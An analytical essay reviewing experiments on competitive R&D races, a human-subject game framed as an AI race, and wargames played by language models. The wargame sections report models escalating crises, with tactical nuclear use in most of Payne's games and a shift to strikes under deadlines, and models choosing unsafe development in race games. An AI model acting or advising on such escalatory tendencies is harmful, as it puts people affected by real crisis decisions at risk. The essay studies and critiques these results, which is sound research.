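Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo later studied races with no fixed end and a series of prizes in *Understanding Perpetual R&D Races* (2010). This is closer to AI, where companies earn revenue from a new model and then start on the next one. In their theory, small changes to the game's parameters determine whether the rivals keep competing or one of them settles into a permanent lead. Participants responded much less to those changes. They invested most when they were nearly level, even in versions where the theory predicted they wouldn't, and in most versions one player tended to gain a lasting lead.

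Other experiments have also found discouragement. In *A Structural Analysis of Disappointment Aversion in a Real Effort Competition* (2012), Gill and Prowse had pairs of people do a tedious computer task one after the other for a prize. The second player tended to try less hard after seeing that the first had done well. Together, the experiments support a weaker version of the theory, in which a close race raises effort and a large gap lowers it, but people who are only slightly behind keep trying.

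These laboratory races reproduce gradual progress and repeated decisions better than the dollar auction does. But participants knew exactly how far ahead their rival was and how many steps remained. An AI company can see its rivals' released models but not the ones they are still testing, and there is no agreed finish line. A company that doesn't know how far behind it is may not be discouraged when it should be.

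Most of the experiments also have only two players. In Ødegaard and Zheng's three-player dollar auction, whoever is in third place keeps trying to jump to the front until the gap becomes too wide. Just before that point, the player in second place stops bidding to give the third a chance, because all three do better in a three-way contest than in a two-way war. This result comes purely from a mathematical model, and real bidders may be less patient. Still, it shows that conclusions about two rivals may not hold for an industry with several serious developers.

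### Deals between level rivals

Silipo (2005) let participants in a patent race cooperate, before the start or along the way. They often cooperated when they were level, and less often when one had a head start. When the prize was small, cooperation usually broke down as they neared the finish.

This fits the two-step example. At the start, each firm expects a profit of about 18 from racing, so both would prefer an equal split of the prize, worth 50 to each. Once one firm is a step ahead, its position is worth 67 and it would refuse an equal split. The firms could still agree on unequal shares, but they would have to settle how much each deserves while the race continued. So the rivals who would otherwise compete hardest may also be the easiest to bring to an agreement, if they talk early. The pauses that players of Intelligence Rising agreed to before anyone had AGI are consistent with this,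 though a patent prize is much easier to divide than control over advanced AI.

People also hold back without an agreement. *Enlarging the market yet decreasing the profit* describes a repeated competition among 108 people in which the prizes depended on what the players invested. When a player's investment shrank the rival's prize, players tended to invest less, and both players ended up with more money. When investing made the potential prize larger, they invested more, and in some cases they would have earned more by staying out. AI companies often say their spending enlarges the market for everyone, which is the condition that led to more spending in this experiment.

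### Moving too soon

A company in a race has to decide when to release a promising system, as well as how much to spend. Anderson, Friedman and Oprea studied a similar decision in *Preemption Games* (2010). Participants watched the value of an investment opportunity rise and fall at random. Each could take it at any time by paying a cost that only that participant knew, but whoever moved first got everything.

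An investor with no rivals does well to wait. If an opportunity costs 50 and is currently worth 60, investing now earns 10, while waiting might bring a chance to earn 30 or 40. If there are rivals, one of them may invest first and leave the investor with nothing. Competition drastically lowered the value at which participants invested, and the player with the lowest cost usually moved first. When participants had competitors, their timing depended little on how fast the value was growing or how much it fluctuated, although a lone investor should consider both.

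This is good evidence that competition makes people wait less, and the researchers had worked out the prediction in advance. Moving early makes AI less safe if a company would have used the extra time to test its system for dangerous behaviour, but if it would have added features, customers only get a less polished product. The participants who moved early gave up some profit but harmed nobody. The rule that the first mover takes everything is also harsher than the AI market, where companies have often released a model after a competitor and still found customers.

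### Why those behind take risks

According to patent-race theory, a laggard tries less hard, while in the race argument it takes more risk. Both can be true, because taking a risk doesn't have to require any effort.

Suppose one player is 10 points behind with one round left. A safe option adds 10 points. A gamble adds 25 points a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, or 6.25 on average. If the leader plays safe, the trailing player is certain to lose by playing safe too, but has a one in four chance of winning by gambling. Gambling is therefore the better way to win, even though it adds fewer points on average.

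Nieken and Sliwka (2010) tested this kind of choice in *Risk-Taking Tournaments*. Two players each chose between a safe and a risky strategy, and one sometimes started ahead. The best choice depends on the size of the lead and on whether the two gambles tend to succeed or fail together. If the gambles always succeed or fail together, the leader can stay ahead by copying the laggard's gamble. If they are independent, copying protects the leader less, and playing safe can be better. Participants mostly behaved as the theory predicted.

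The difference matters for the claim that AI companies copy each other's unsafe conduct. If two companies adopt the same untested training method, they will probably get similar results, so a leader has a good reason to copy a laggard who tries it. But if a laggard saves time by neglecting security, the leader gains much less by doing the same, because one company can suffer a break-in while the other doesn't.

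The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from weightlifting. Lifters announce the weight they will attempt before each lift, so Genakos and Pagliero could measure risk-taking separately from performance. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (2012), they found that lifters just behind the leaders took more risk than those in front or far behind. Lifters near the top also performed worse than expected, even though they had the most to gain.

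The lifters were professionals competing for large rewards, which answers a common complaint about student experiments. But nobody assigned their ranks at random, so lifters just behind the leaders may differ from those far behind in ways other than rank. A failed lift also harms only the lifter, whereas much of the harm from an AI company's risk may fall on other people, which gives the company another reason to take it.

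In the two-step race, the laggard has reason both to spend less than the leader and to take more risk, because its position is worth only 1.6 and the leader's is worth 67. The laggard spends 4.7 and the leader spends 14.1. The laggard should also accept a gamble with a 10% chance of drawing level and a 90% chance of elimination, because drawing level is worth 25, which makes the gamble worth 2.5. The leader should refuse a gamble with a 10% chance of winning outright and a 90% chance of elimination, because that gamble is worth only 10.

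How much a competitor spends and whether it gambles both depend on the gap between rivals. Level rivals have the strongest reason to spend. A rival slightly behind has a reason to gamble and will probably keep spending too. One hopelessly behind may do neither, because even a successful gamble wouldn't change its position. A good second prize would also make a laggard more careful, and in AI a company in second or third place can still earn a great deal. We should therefore worry most about a competitor close enough behind that one shortcut could put it in front, especially if it would get little for finishing second.

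To test this directly, researchers would need to let people choose effort and risk separately. In Fernández Domingos and Han's AI race experiment, the Unsafe option is both faster and riskier, and a player who is discouraged by falling behind cannot stop racing.

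## An experiment framed as an AI race

Most of the laboratory evidence so far comes from contests in which nobody could cut corners on safety. Fernández Domingos and Han gave participants that option in what seems to be the only published human-subject experiment framed as an AI race. The paper's title says that falling behind drives unsafe development. The data better support another claim, that players copy a rival's unsafe choices. The experiment can't show whether competition caused either pattern.

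### The rules in pounds and pence

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants were paid £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5. To measure their taste for risk, they first chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70 points. Then they read the rules of the race and had five attempts at a comprehension test. 27 participants failed the test, 87 ran out of time before the race, and a few others dropped out or lost their partner.

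That left 340 people who finished. Completion rates ranged from 66% in the version with a 10% maximum risk to 81% in the version with a 60% maximum, so the groups may differ in who dropped out as well as in nationality.

The published instructions describe two companies in a "technological race" and never mention AI, so the link to AI comes mostly from the paper. Participants were therefore less likely to be acting out what they had read about AI companies.

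A point was worth 2 pence. The table shows what a player earned in each round.

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 point | 0.6 points |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 points | 2 points |

The extra 1.4 points for choosing Unsafe are worth only about 3 pence. The prize for finishing first is 100 points, so the main attraction of Unsafe is the extra half step.

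Suppose Maya and Tom play the 60% version, and the race ends after five rounds.

| Round | Maya | Tom | Maya's steps | Tom's steps | Maya's points | Tom's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2.5 | 3 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 5.5 | 5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 7 | 6.5 | 9.4 | 7.6 |

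Maya wins by half a step, and the prize takes her total to 109.4 points, or £2.19. But she chose Unsafe in four of the five rounds, so she has a 48% chance of losing everything ($0.6 \times 4/5$), and her expected total is 56.9 points. Tom chose Unsafe three times, but losers face no setback, so he keeps his 7.6 points (15 pence).

If Maya had chosen Safe in the last round, she and Tom would have tied and split the prize. She would have had 58 points and a 36% risk, for an average of 37.1 points. Unsafe was therefore a much better bet. It would have been slightly better even in the 90% version, averaging 30.6 points against 26.7 for Safe.

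### Why a higher risk made no difference

Both pre-registered predictions failed. Fernández Domingos and Han had expected participants to be more cautious when the risk was higher, but from the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time in the 90% version and 55.8% in the 60% version. The published statistics are roughly compatible with a true difference of up to 6 percentage points in either direction, so a small effect is possible but a large one is unlikely.

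Risk tolerance made no clear difference either. Participants who had picked riskier gambles chose Unsafe slightly less often, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The rules suggest that people in the race may take risks because the payoffs favor it, not because they ignore danger. Whoever is ahead wins the entire prize, while the risk builds up gradually. Suppose Tom always chooses Safe in a race of nine rounds, the average length. Maya can then win with a single Unsafe choice, which carries a risk of 6.7% in the 60% version and 10% in the 90% version. A sensible player would take that risk in both versions, because Maya can expect about 103 points in the first and 99 in the second, compared with 59 if she ties by always choosing Safe.

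A cautious player can also have a reason to choose Unsafe often. Suppose Tom always chooses Unsafe in the 90% version. If Maya does the same, they tie, and she can expect only 6.8 points. If she instead chooses Safe in the first round and Unsafe in the other eight, she finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points for certain. Tom wins the race but can expect only 11.8. Maya runs no risk because she deliberately lost, even though she chose Unsafe 89% of the time.

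The share of Unsafe choices is therefore a poor measure of how much danger people accepted. A better one would be each player's chance of a setback, counted as zero for those who lost.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version because the first results had surprised them and a revised model suggested that a lower risk would make a clearer difference. Participants chose Unsafe more often in this version than in the others, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the main regressions adjusted for nationality and other characteristics.

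This version also isn't much of a dilemma, because both players do slightly better by racing. Two players who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 points each, while two who always choose Safe get 59. Mutual safety becomes the better outcome only when the maximum risk exceeds about 13%. Only the 60% and 90% versions have the race argument's central feature, that both sides would do better if both went slower.

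### Copying a rival

After both predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns in how each race unfolded. They used regressions to estimate how a player's choice depended on both players' previous choices and on who was ahead.

The rival's previous choice was the most consistent predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. In the fullest regression its coefficient is 0.61, so among players who had just chosen Safe themselves, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe choice as after a Safe one ($e^{0.61} \approx 1.8$). For example, a player who chose Unsafe half the time after a rival's Safe choice would do so about 65% of the time after an Unsafe one. In a simpler regression that averages over all players, the ratio is about 2.3.

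In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the same data with a machine-learning model. The rival's last choice was the most influential of the model's five predictors, accounting for 48% of their total influence. The team includes Fernández Domingos and Han, and no new people played, so this is a check on the method rather than a replication.

The pattern is weaker in the regression that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance to test risk preferences. This regression also allows some pairs to be more prone to Unsafe choices than others. In it, the odds of an Unsafe choice are only about 1.3 times as high after a rival's Unsafe choice, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may only reflect pairs in which both players preferred the Unsafe option. But a pair could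 also have become more Unsafe because the players copied each other, in which case the regression removes part of the effect it is supposed to measure.

Fernández Domingos and Han also report that winners and losers in the same pair tended to have similar Unsafe rates. This adds little evidence that players responded to each other, because an outright winner is always the player who chose Unsafe more often. If the winner chose it in 30% of rounds, the loser must have chosen it in fewer than 30%, even if the two ignored each other. For the same reason, Pham and colleagues' finding that winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers is no evidence about motives.

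The opening rounds offer a cleaner test. Players were strangers matched at random, and they made their first choice before seeing any of the other's moves, so a rival's first move can't be a reaction to the player. If people whose rival opened with Unsafe were more likely to choose Unsafe in round two, the rival's move would be the likely cause. Fernández Domingos and Han don't report this comparison, but the data are public, so others could make it.

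A player's first choice also predicted their later choices, though only weakly in the fullest regression. Fernández Domingos and Han call this early momentum, but it could equally be that some players prefer Unsafe from the start and keep choosing it.

### Does falling behind matter?

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is much more fragile. In the fullest regression, the coefficient for being a step further ahead is −0.296 (p = 0.048). A player who is one step behind therefore has about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe than one who is level, so a 50% chance becomes about 57%. Leaving out the player's first-round choice shrinks the coefficient to −0.238, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.113).

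Both coefficients also apply only when the two players have just chosen Safe, because the regression allows the effect of position to vary with what each player did in the previous round. For a player who has just chosen Unsafe, the coefficient increases by 0.466, from $-0.296$ to $+0.170$, which reverses its sign.

| Previous round | Odds of choosing Unsafe for a player one step behind, compared with a level player |
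|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 34% higher |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | 8% higher |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | 16% lower |
| Both chose Unsafe | 19% lower |

People who had just played cautiously were more likely to switch to Unsafe if they were behind. People who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. We can't tell from the published figures whether the last three estimates differ from zero.

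The situation that fits the title is also fairly uncommon. Players chose Unsafe about 58% of the time, so if they chose independently, both would choose Safe in only about 18% of rounds. Copying each other would raise that figure. In a simpler regression that averages over all four situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but this difference isn't statistically significant either.

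The effect of position is hard to isolate because each Unsafe choice adds half a step, so a player who is one step behind has chosen Unsafe exactly two fewer times than the rival. Bold players therefore tend to end up in front, which could hide a real tendency for people to take risks when they fall behind. But players who are behind have also faced a rival who chose Unsafe more often, so retaliation for something the rival did three rounds earlier would look the same in the data as fear of losing.

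Some laggards may also have risked nothing by choosing Unsafe. A participant who had given up on winning could choose it in every remaining round and collect the extra 3 pence. A real company in third place, however, can still have a serious accident.

Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the pattern to fear of falling behind, but they didn't measure fear. They asked participants afterwards to explain their choices, but the paper doesn't report the answers, which might show whether people were trying to catch up.

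Pham and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups by how they played. About half started aggressively and tended to copy their rival, and 39% started cautiously. Only 5.6% were in the group that seemed to be trying to catch up. The boundaries between the groups are blurry, so these figures are rough, but they don't suggest that falling behind drove most participants' choices.

A better experiment would give a randomly chosen player a head start. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* describes a race in which researchers varied the starting positions. The followers invested the least, though a follower can invest less and still take more risk.

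### What would people do without a rival?

Every participant had a rival and could win a prize by finishing first. Without a group that faced no competition, the experiment can't show that competition caused the Unsafe choices. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they kept the competition constant. They still suggest that policy should aim to reduce competitive pressure, which may be good advice but doesn't follow from this experiment.

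The missing comparison matters because people who clicked at random would choose Unsafe 50% of the time, not much less than the 56% in the two riskier versions. Even the regression with the most variables predicts individual choices only a little better than a guess based on the average. Some participants may have been confused, bored or curious about what would happen.

Researchers could find out by having people play alone and giving each of them 50 points regardless of how far they got. Suppose the 60% version lasted nine rounds, with Safe paying 1 point and Unsafe 2.4. Always choosing Safe would earn 59 points, and a single Unsafe choice would reduce the expected total to 56.4, so someone who cared only about money would never choose Unsafe. If people playing alone still chose it half the time, competition could explain very little of the behaviour in the race, whereas if they chose it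 only 10% of the time, competition would explain most of it.

The game also leaves out harm to other people, which is the main concern in the race argument. Someone willing to gamble with £2 of their own might refuse to gamble with a stranger's £2, or might care less about losing it. The researchers could test this by having some setbacks wipe out a bystander's payment.

Players might also have behaved differently if they could have talked to each other, as contestants did in some of the raffles. They could, however, see their rival's progress, previous choice and accumulated risk, while real companies know much less about each other's safety work. Companies also make decisions through boards and teams, whereas each player decided alone and had two minutes to choose.

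Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, which describes the project that funded the work, proposes studying penalties for unsafe behaviour, rewards for safe behaviour and safety agreements, but the published experiment includes none of these. Results on them would be more useful to a government than another estimate of how often people choose Unsafe, because a government can change the penalties but can't easily remove the competition.

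### A model that fits too easily

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a computer model of the race, with a population of 100 simulated players who each follow one of four strategies. The strategies are to always choose Safe, to always choose Unsafe, to start with Safe and then copy the rival's previous choice, or to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival's previous choice.

The simulated players sometimes switch strategy at random, and sometimes compare their earnings with another player's and copy that player's strategy with probability

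$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta d}}$$

where $d$ is how much more the other strategy earns and $\beta$ is how strongly earnings matter. With $\beta = 2$, a player almost always copies a strategy that earns 5 points more. With $\beta = 0.01$, the player does so 51% of the time, little better than a coin flip.

The table compares the model's predictions at $\beta = 2$, as Pham and colleagues report them, with what participants did from the second round on.

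| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices predicted by the model | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 56.4% |

The model predicts that Unsafe choices drop sharply between the 60% and 90% versions, but participants' behaviour didn't change. To get a better fit, Fernández Domingos and Han made random switching more common and lowered $\beta$ to 0.01. The model then reproduces the broad pattern, with more Unsafe choices in the 10% version and little difference between the other two.

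This fit is weak confirmation. The three averages are close together and not far above 50%, so many models with plenty of randomness would produce similar averages. The researchers also chose the copying strategies after their regressions had suggested that people copy, so the fit isn't new evidence of copying. None of the four strategies depends on who is ahead, so the model doesn't support the claim about falling behind.

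The revised model made one successful prediction, that behaviour would differ more at a lower risk. But almost any theory would predict more Unsafe choices when they are less dangerous. A harder test would be to keep the fitted values, change the size of the prize, and publish the predicted rate of Unsafe choices before anyone plays.

### The nearest alternatives

No other experiment in which people play an AI race for money seems to have come out by December 2026. The nearest alternatives are surveys that randomly assign people to read different messages. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes one in which Americans read that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read a short article calling for heavy investment to stay ahead. Others read one of two articles warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other Stephen Hawking.

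Only the article quoting Musk clearly changed people's views. It reduced support for more US investment in military AI by 27%. Overall, respondents weakly supported both more military investment and cooperation with China, even though they were told in the questions that investment might make the arms race worse and that cooperation would mean giving up some American advantages. Their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated.

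So the public may not see racing and cooperating as alternatives, whereas a player in the experiment has to choose between Safe and Unsafe. But survey respondents gave up nothing by agreeing with a statement, and none had a rival who might pull ahead while they cooperated.

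## Wargames played by language models

Many experiments that could settle open questions about AI races need hundreds of paid participants, and a wargame takes hours of officials' time. Human wargames are costly and opaque, according to CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play the same game hundreds of times while researchers change one detail at a time.

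Wargames played by language models help predict how an AI race would go only if the models act roughly as people would. So far they often haven't, and it is hard to know in advance where they will differ from people.

### Experts and models in the same crisis

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of invented nations. Most of the models escalated, some got into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons, according to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Those models are long out of date. Without people playing the same game, we also can't tell whether people would have escalated less.

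In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared models directly with people. They recruited 214 people with military, government, intelligence or academic backgrounds and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president on a confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Over two moves, the teams chose from 21 possible actions, such as holding fire or firing on the boats. The human sessions ran from August 2023 to November 2024, according to the archive record by Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, *AI GONE AWRY Game*. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then played the same game, 80 times for each version of the instructions.

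GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions at rates that were not statistically significantly different from the experts', compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newest model was the least similar to the experts by this measure. With only 48 human teams, the comparison may have missed some real differences.

The count also gives every action equal weight. GPT-3.5 had the best score, but it was more likely than the other two models to fire on the Chinese boats. It fired more often when it was given the president's instructions, which told players to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis.

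A single model wrote the whole discussion for each simulated team of six. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing all the advisers as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to the team's choices, although human teams with such different members would very likely choose differently.

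### Nuclear crises with newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games, against each other and against copies of themselves. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

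In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side.

Part of this may come from the simulation's accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident turned a lesser choice into a full attack. Payne's totals include those two cases, so they may also include some accidental tactical strikes.

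Deadlines also seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that each deadline was part of a particular scenario, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of the rest of the scenario. But *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports something similar in a simpler game of conflict, where every observed game with a fixed end led to war.

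Game theory predicts this because restraint earns nothing in the last round, so players have no reason for it in the round before, and so on back to the start. People don't always reason this way, as shown by the contestants who kept deals they could have profited from breaking. The models may be following game theory more closely than people would.

The most relevant of Payne's scenarios to an AI race involve a rising power and a declining one. In all of them, models argued for acting before an opportunity passed. This is limited support for the claim that a trailing state may attack, because the scenario given to the rising power already included the line "this opportunity may not come again".

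League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe different versions of a crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. In the first version, the model players set their own goals and avoided war, though they held nuclear demonstrations. When Red was given new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. They used nuclear weapons only when Red had an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

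This suggests that the models escalate because of the goals they are given. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also described moves in their own words, while Payne's chose from a list, and League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered. Researchers could find out by giving one model all four combinations of open or assigned goals and written or listed moves. A few human teams should play the same four games, because people might also escalate when told to win.

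### An AI race between copies

Pham and colleagues re-analysed the data from Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment and also had language models play the race game. Each model in the table played 30 races against a copy of itself.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
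| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

Of the models, GPT-5.4-nano matched the human participants most closely, but only on average. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among the human participants, but about half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none of them.

Claude Opus 5 would have been a misleading substitute for the participants. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk of a setback was 10%, and almost never when it was 90%. Its average of 33% implies that it almost never chose Unsafe at 60% either. Among people, the rate of Unsafe choices fell by only about 8 percentage points between the 10% and 60% versions. A researcher who first tested the experiment on Opus 5 would have predicted the direction of the effect correctly but overestimated its size by a factor of more than ten.

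Opus 5's behaviour was reasonable, since at each level of risk it mostly made the choice that was better for both sides. But it was playing a copy of itself. Two copies can arrive at the same cautious choice without talking because they think alike, which rival companies can't count on doing.

The evidence from language models on whether laggards take more risk is also inconclusive. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal occurred because Unsafe choices put a player in front, which also makes the human results hard to interpret. GPT-5.4-nano's choices hardly depended on its position.

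A model can also make plausible moves without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues quizzed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small older model. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but the quiz tested only Qwen.

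Better understanding may not make a model behave more like a person. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews earlier research and finds that models often resemble people on average but become more deterministic as they become more capable. Opus 5's sharp switch between Safe and Unsafe fits this pattern. Developers have since released stronger models than those in Payne's and Pham's studies, so the rates in those studies may already be out of date.

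### Where the errors come from

Small changes in a prompt can change a model's choices. In one test with Qwen, Pham and colleagues replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. The rules were the same whichever letter meant Safe, but changing the background story shifted the model's choices by up to 34 percentage points when P meant Safe and made no difference when Q did.

Wording can also determine whether a model will play a wargame. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. Its experiment instead presents a launch as the highest of eleven levels of pressure in a dispute between fictional countries.

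The models' training data is another problem. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data. According to The Decoder, Jacquelyn Schneider, one of the researchers behind the Taiwan game, told Politico that the AI is "always playing Curtis LeMay", the hawkish Cold War general.

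This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because GPT-5.2 was presumably trained on the same books, yet it was restrained in games without a deadline. Payne suggests this restraint may come from later training that rewards harmless answers. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the small model Mistral 7B often drifted towards negotiation even when its assigned character wouldn't have. So training can distort play towards either escalation or restraint.

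A newer model may have been trained on Fernández Domingos and Han's paper, and could then reproduce the human results of their race experiment from memory. A fair test would compare the model's predictions with the results of an unpublished experiment.

Supposedly different players may also be too similar. Suppose the results of any two games played by one model have a correlation of $\rho$, because the same habits influence both. For estimating what players in general would do, $n$ games are then worth only

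$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 80 games are worth about 9, and even a million are worth fewer than 10. Running more games gives a more precise picture of that model, but it doesn't add more people.

Assigning personalities doesn't reliably fix this. Describing advisers as pacifists or sociopaths had no effect in the Taiwan game. In the race experiment, which used a very different game and instructions, changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised a model's rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. This exaggerated the effect of character, since people's own taste for risk had barely mattered in the race.

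In a freeform game, a model may also be the adjudicator. Brennan and colleagues' system, Snow Globe, can play characters, introduce new events and evaluate the outcome. If one model does all of this, the same mistake can affect both the moves and the rulings. A model that overestimates how well threats work will make more of them as a player and then rule that they succeeded. Human facilitators can have similar biases, but they don't usually play every team as well. Pham and colleagues avoided the problem by having ordinary software calculate the results. Where moves are too open-ended for that, researchers could send the same moves to several models and to human adjudicators, and see how often they disagree.

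### Human players are peculiar too

Human players are an imperfect standard of comparison. League and Dawson note that they bring biases from their careers, vary from day to day, and tend to act more readily in a game than they would in reality. Controlling for all of this would take more games than even a well-funded organisation could run.

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, replies that human quirks are part of what a wargame should capture. Players hold grudges and forget things, as leaders do in a real crisis. That is a good reason to use human players, although a volunteer's grudge against the facilitator is weak evidence of how a president would treat a rival.

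If human players err in different directions, recruiting more varied players will partly cancel out their errors, but repeating a game with one model repeats that model's errors. I'd therefore trust ten varied human teams over a thousand runs of one model for predicting what people will do. I'd still use the model to find confusing rules before the human teams play.

Panda and Reddie go further and call it a "category error" to treat games between models as wargames, because wargames exist to study human judgment. That seems too strong if a model's play has been tested against human play and found similar, but such tests are still rare. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which had models bargain over Greenland, acknowledges that no people played the same game and recommends having students or experts do so. For AI races, the most useful test would be whether a model can predict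 how people respond to a new rule, such as a penalty for unsafe development, which is much harder than matching an average that researchers already know.

### When the model is the adviser

If a government asks a language model what to do about a rival's AI programme, the model's own tendencies matter whether or not they resemble a person's. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reports that military organisations have begun using models in wargames for insight into real decisions. The paper reviews 100 studies and argues that models are quickly approaching expert ability in strategic planning, and that this makes research on their safety more urgent. A model with that ability could be a very influential adviser even if it imitated human leaders poorly.

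People seem willing to listen to advice from language models. In a game that In-Q-Tel and the CIA held in April 2025, six people worked with assistants based on GPT-4o. Brennan and colleagues report that the players were generally receptive to the assistants' recommendations, and three-quarters of those surveyed said their assistant had suggested something they hadn't considered. The group was very small, and the players chose assistants with labels such as "Pacifist" and "Aggressor", so they had some control over the kind of advice they got.

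As evidence about AI advisers, GPT-5.2's change under a deadline is worrying even if no human would have behaved the same way. An adviser that seems cautious in ordinary tests might recommend something drastic when a rival is weeks from deploying a powerful system. But Payne's models were playing leaders, and a model that chooses a strike in that role won't necessarily recommend one to an official who asks for options. Researchers could test this in an AI race game by randomly giving some human teams an AI assistant and varying whether the game has a deadline. This would show how the advice changes what people do, which games between models can't show.

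## How well wargames have matched real decisions

Researchers can judge a language model's play by comparing it with human play, but they have rarely compared human play with real decisions. The best evidence comes from role-plays of past conflicts, such as pay disputes and a corporate takeover. People acting out these conflicts reached the real decision about 60% of the time, roughly twice as often as people who only tried to predict it. Researchers have much less evidence about wars and nuclear crises.

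### Acting out old disputes

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared three ways of predicting the decisions made in six real conflicts. Some people acted out the conflict, some read about it and used their own judgment, and game theorists made their own predictions. For each conflict, everyone chose from the same list of three to six possible decisions. The conflicts were obscure enough that few participants recognised them, and Green disguised some of the details.

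In one conflict, nurses had gone on strike because management offered them a much smaller pay rise than it had given to junior doctors and intensive care nurses. Each group had five people: two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. They each read their role and then a description of the dispute, and bargained in character. If the two sides hadn't agreed after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help. The group then marked the option closest to its agreement, which Green counted as its prediction. Eighteen of the 22 predictions matched the real settlement.

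On average across the six conflicts, role-players matched the real decision 64% of the time, game theorists 37%, and people using their own judgment 28%. Random guessing would have scored 27%.

The game theorists did best on a conflict between a drug company and its customers, which they predicted correctly 84% of the time, against 76% for the role-players. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, excluded this conflict because nobody played the customers, so the two sides never interacted. On the other five conflicts, the role-players were right 61% of the time and the game theorists 28%, which was no better than chance.

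Some critics suggested that game theory might suit other kinds of conflict better. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore added three conflicts of types that game theorists had tried to forecast. In one, from 1975, Syria had reduced the flow of the Euphrates into Iraq and both countries were massing troops on the border. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for all eight conflicts in which the parties interacted.

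| Conflict | Chance | Own judgment | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists against their government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
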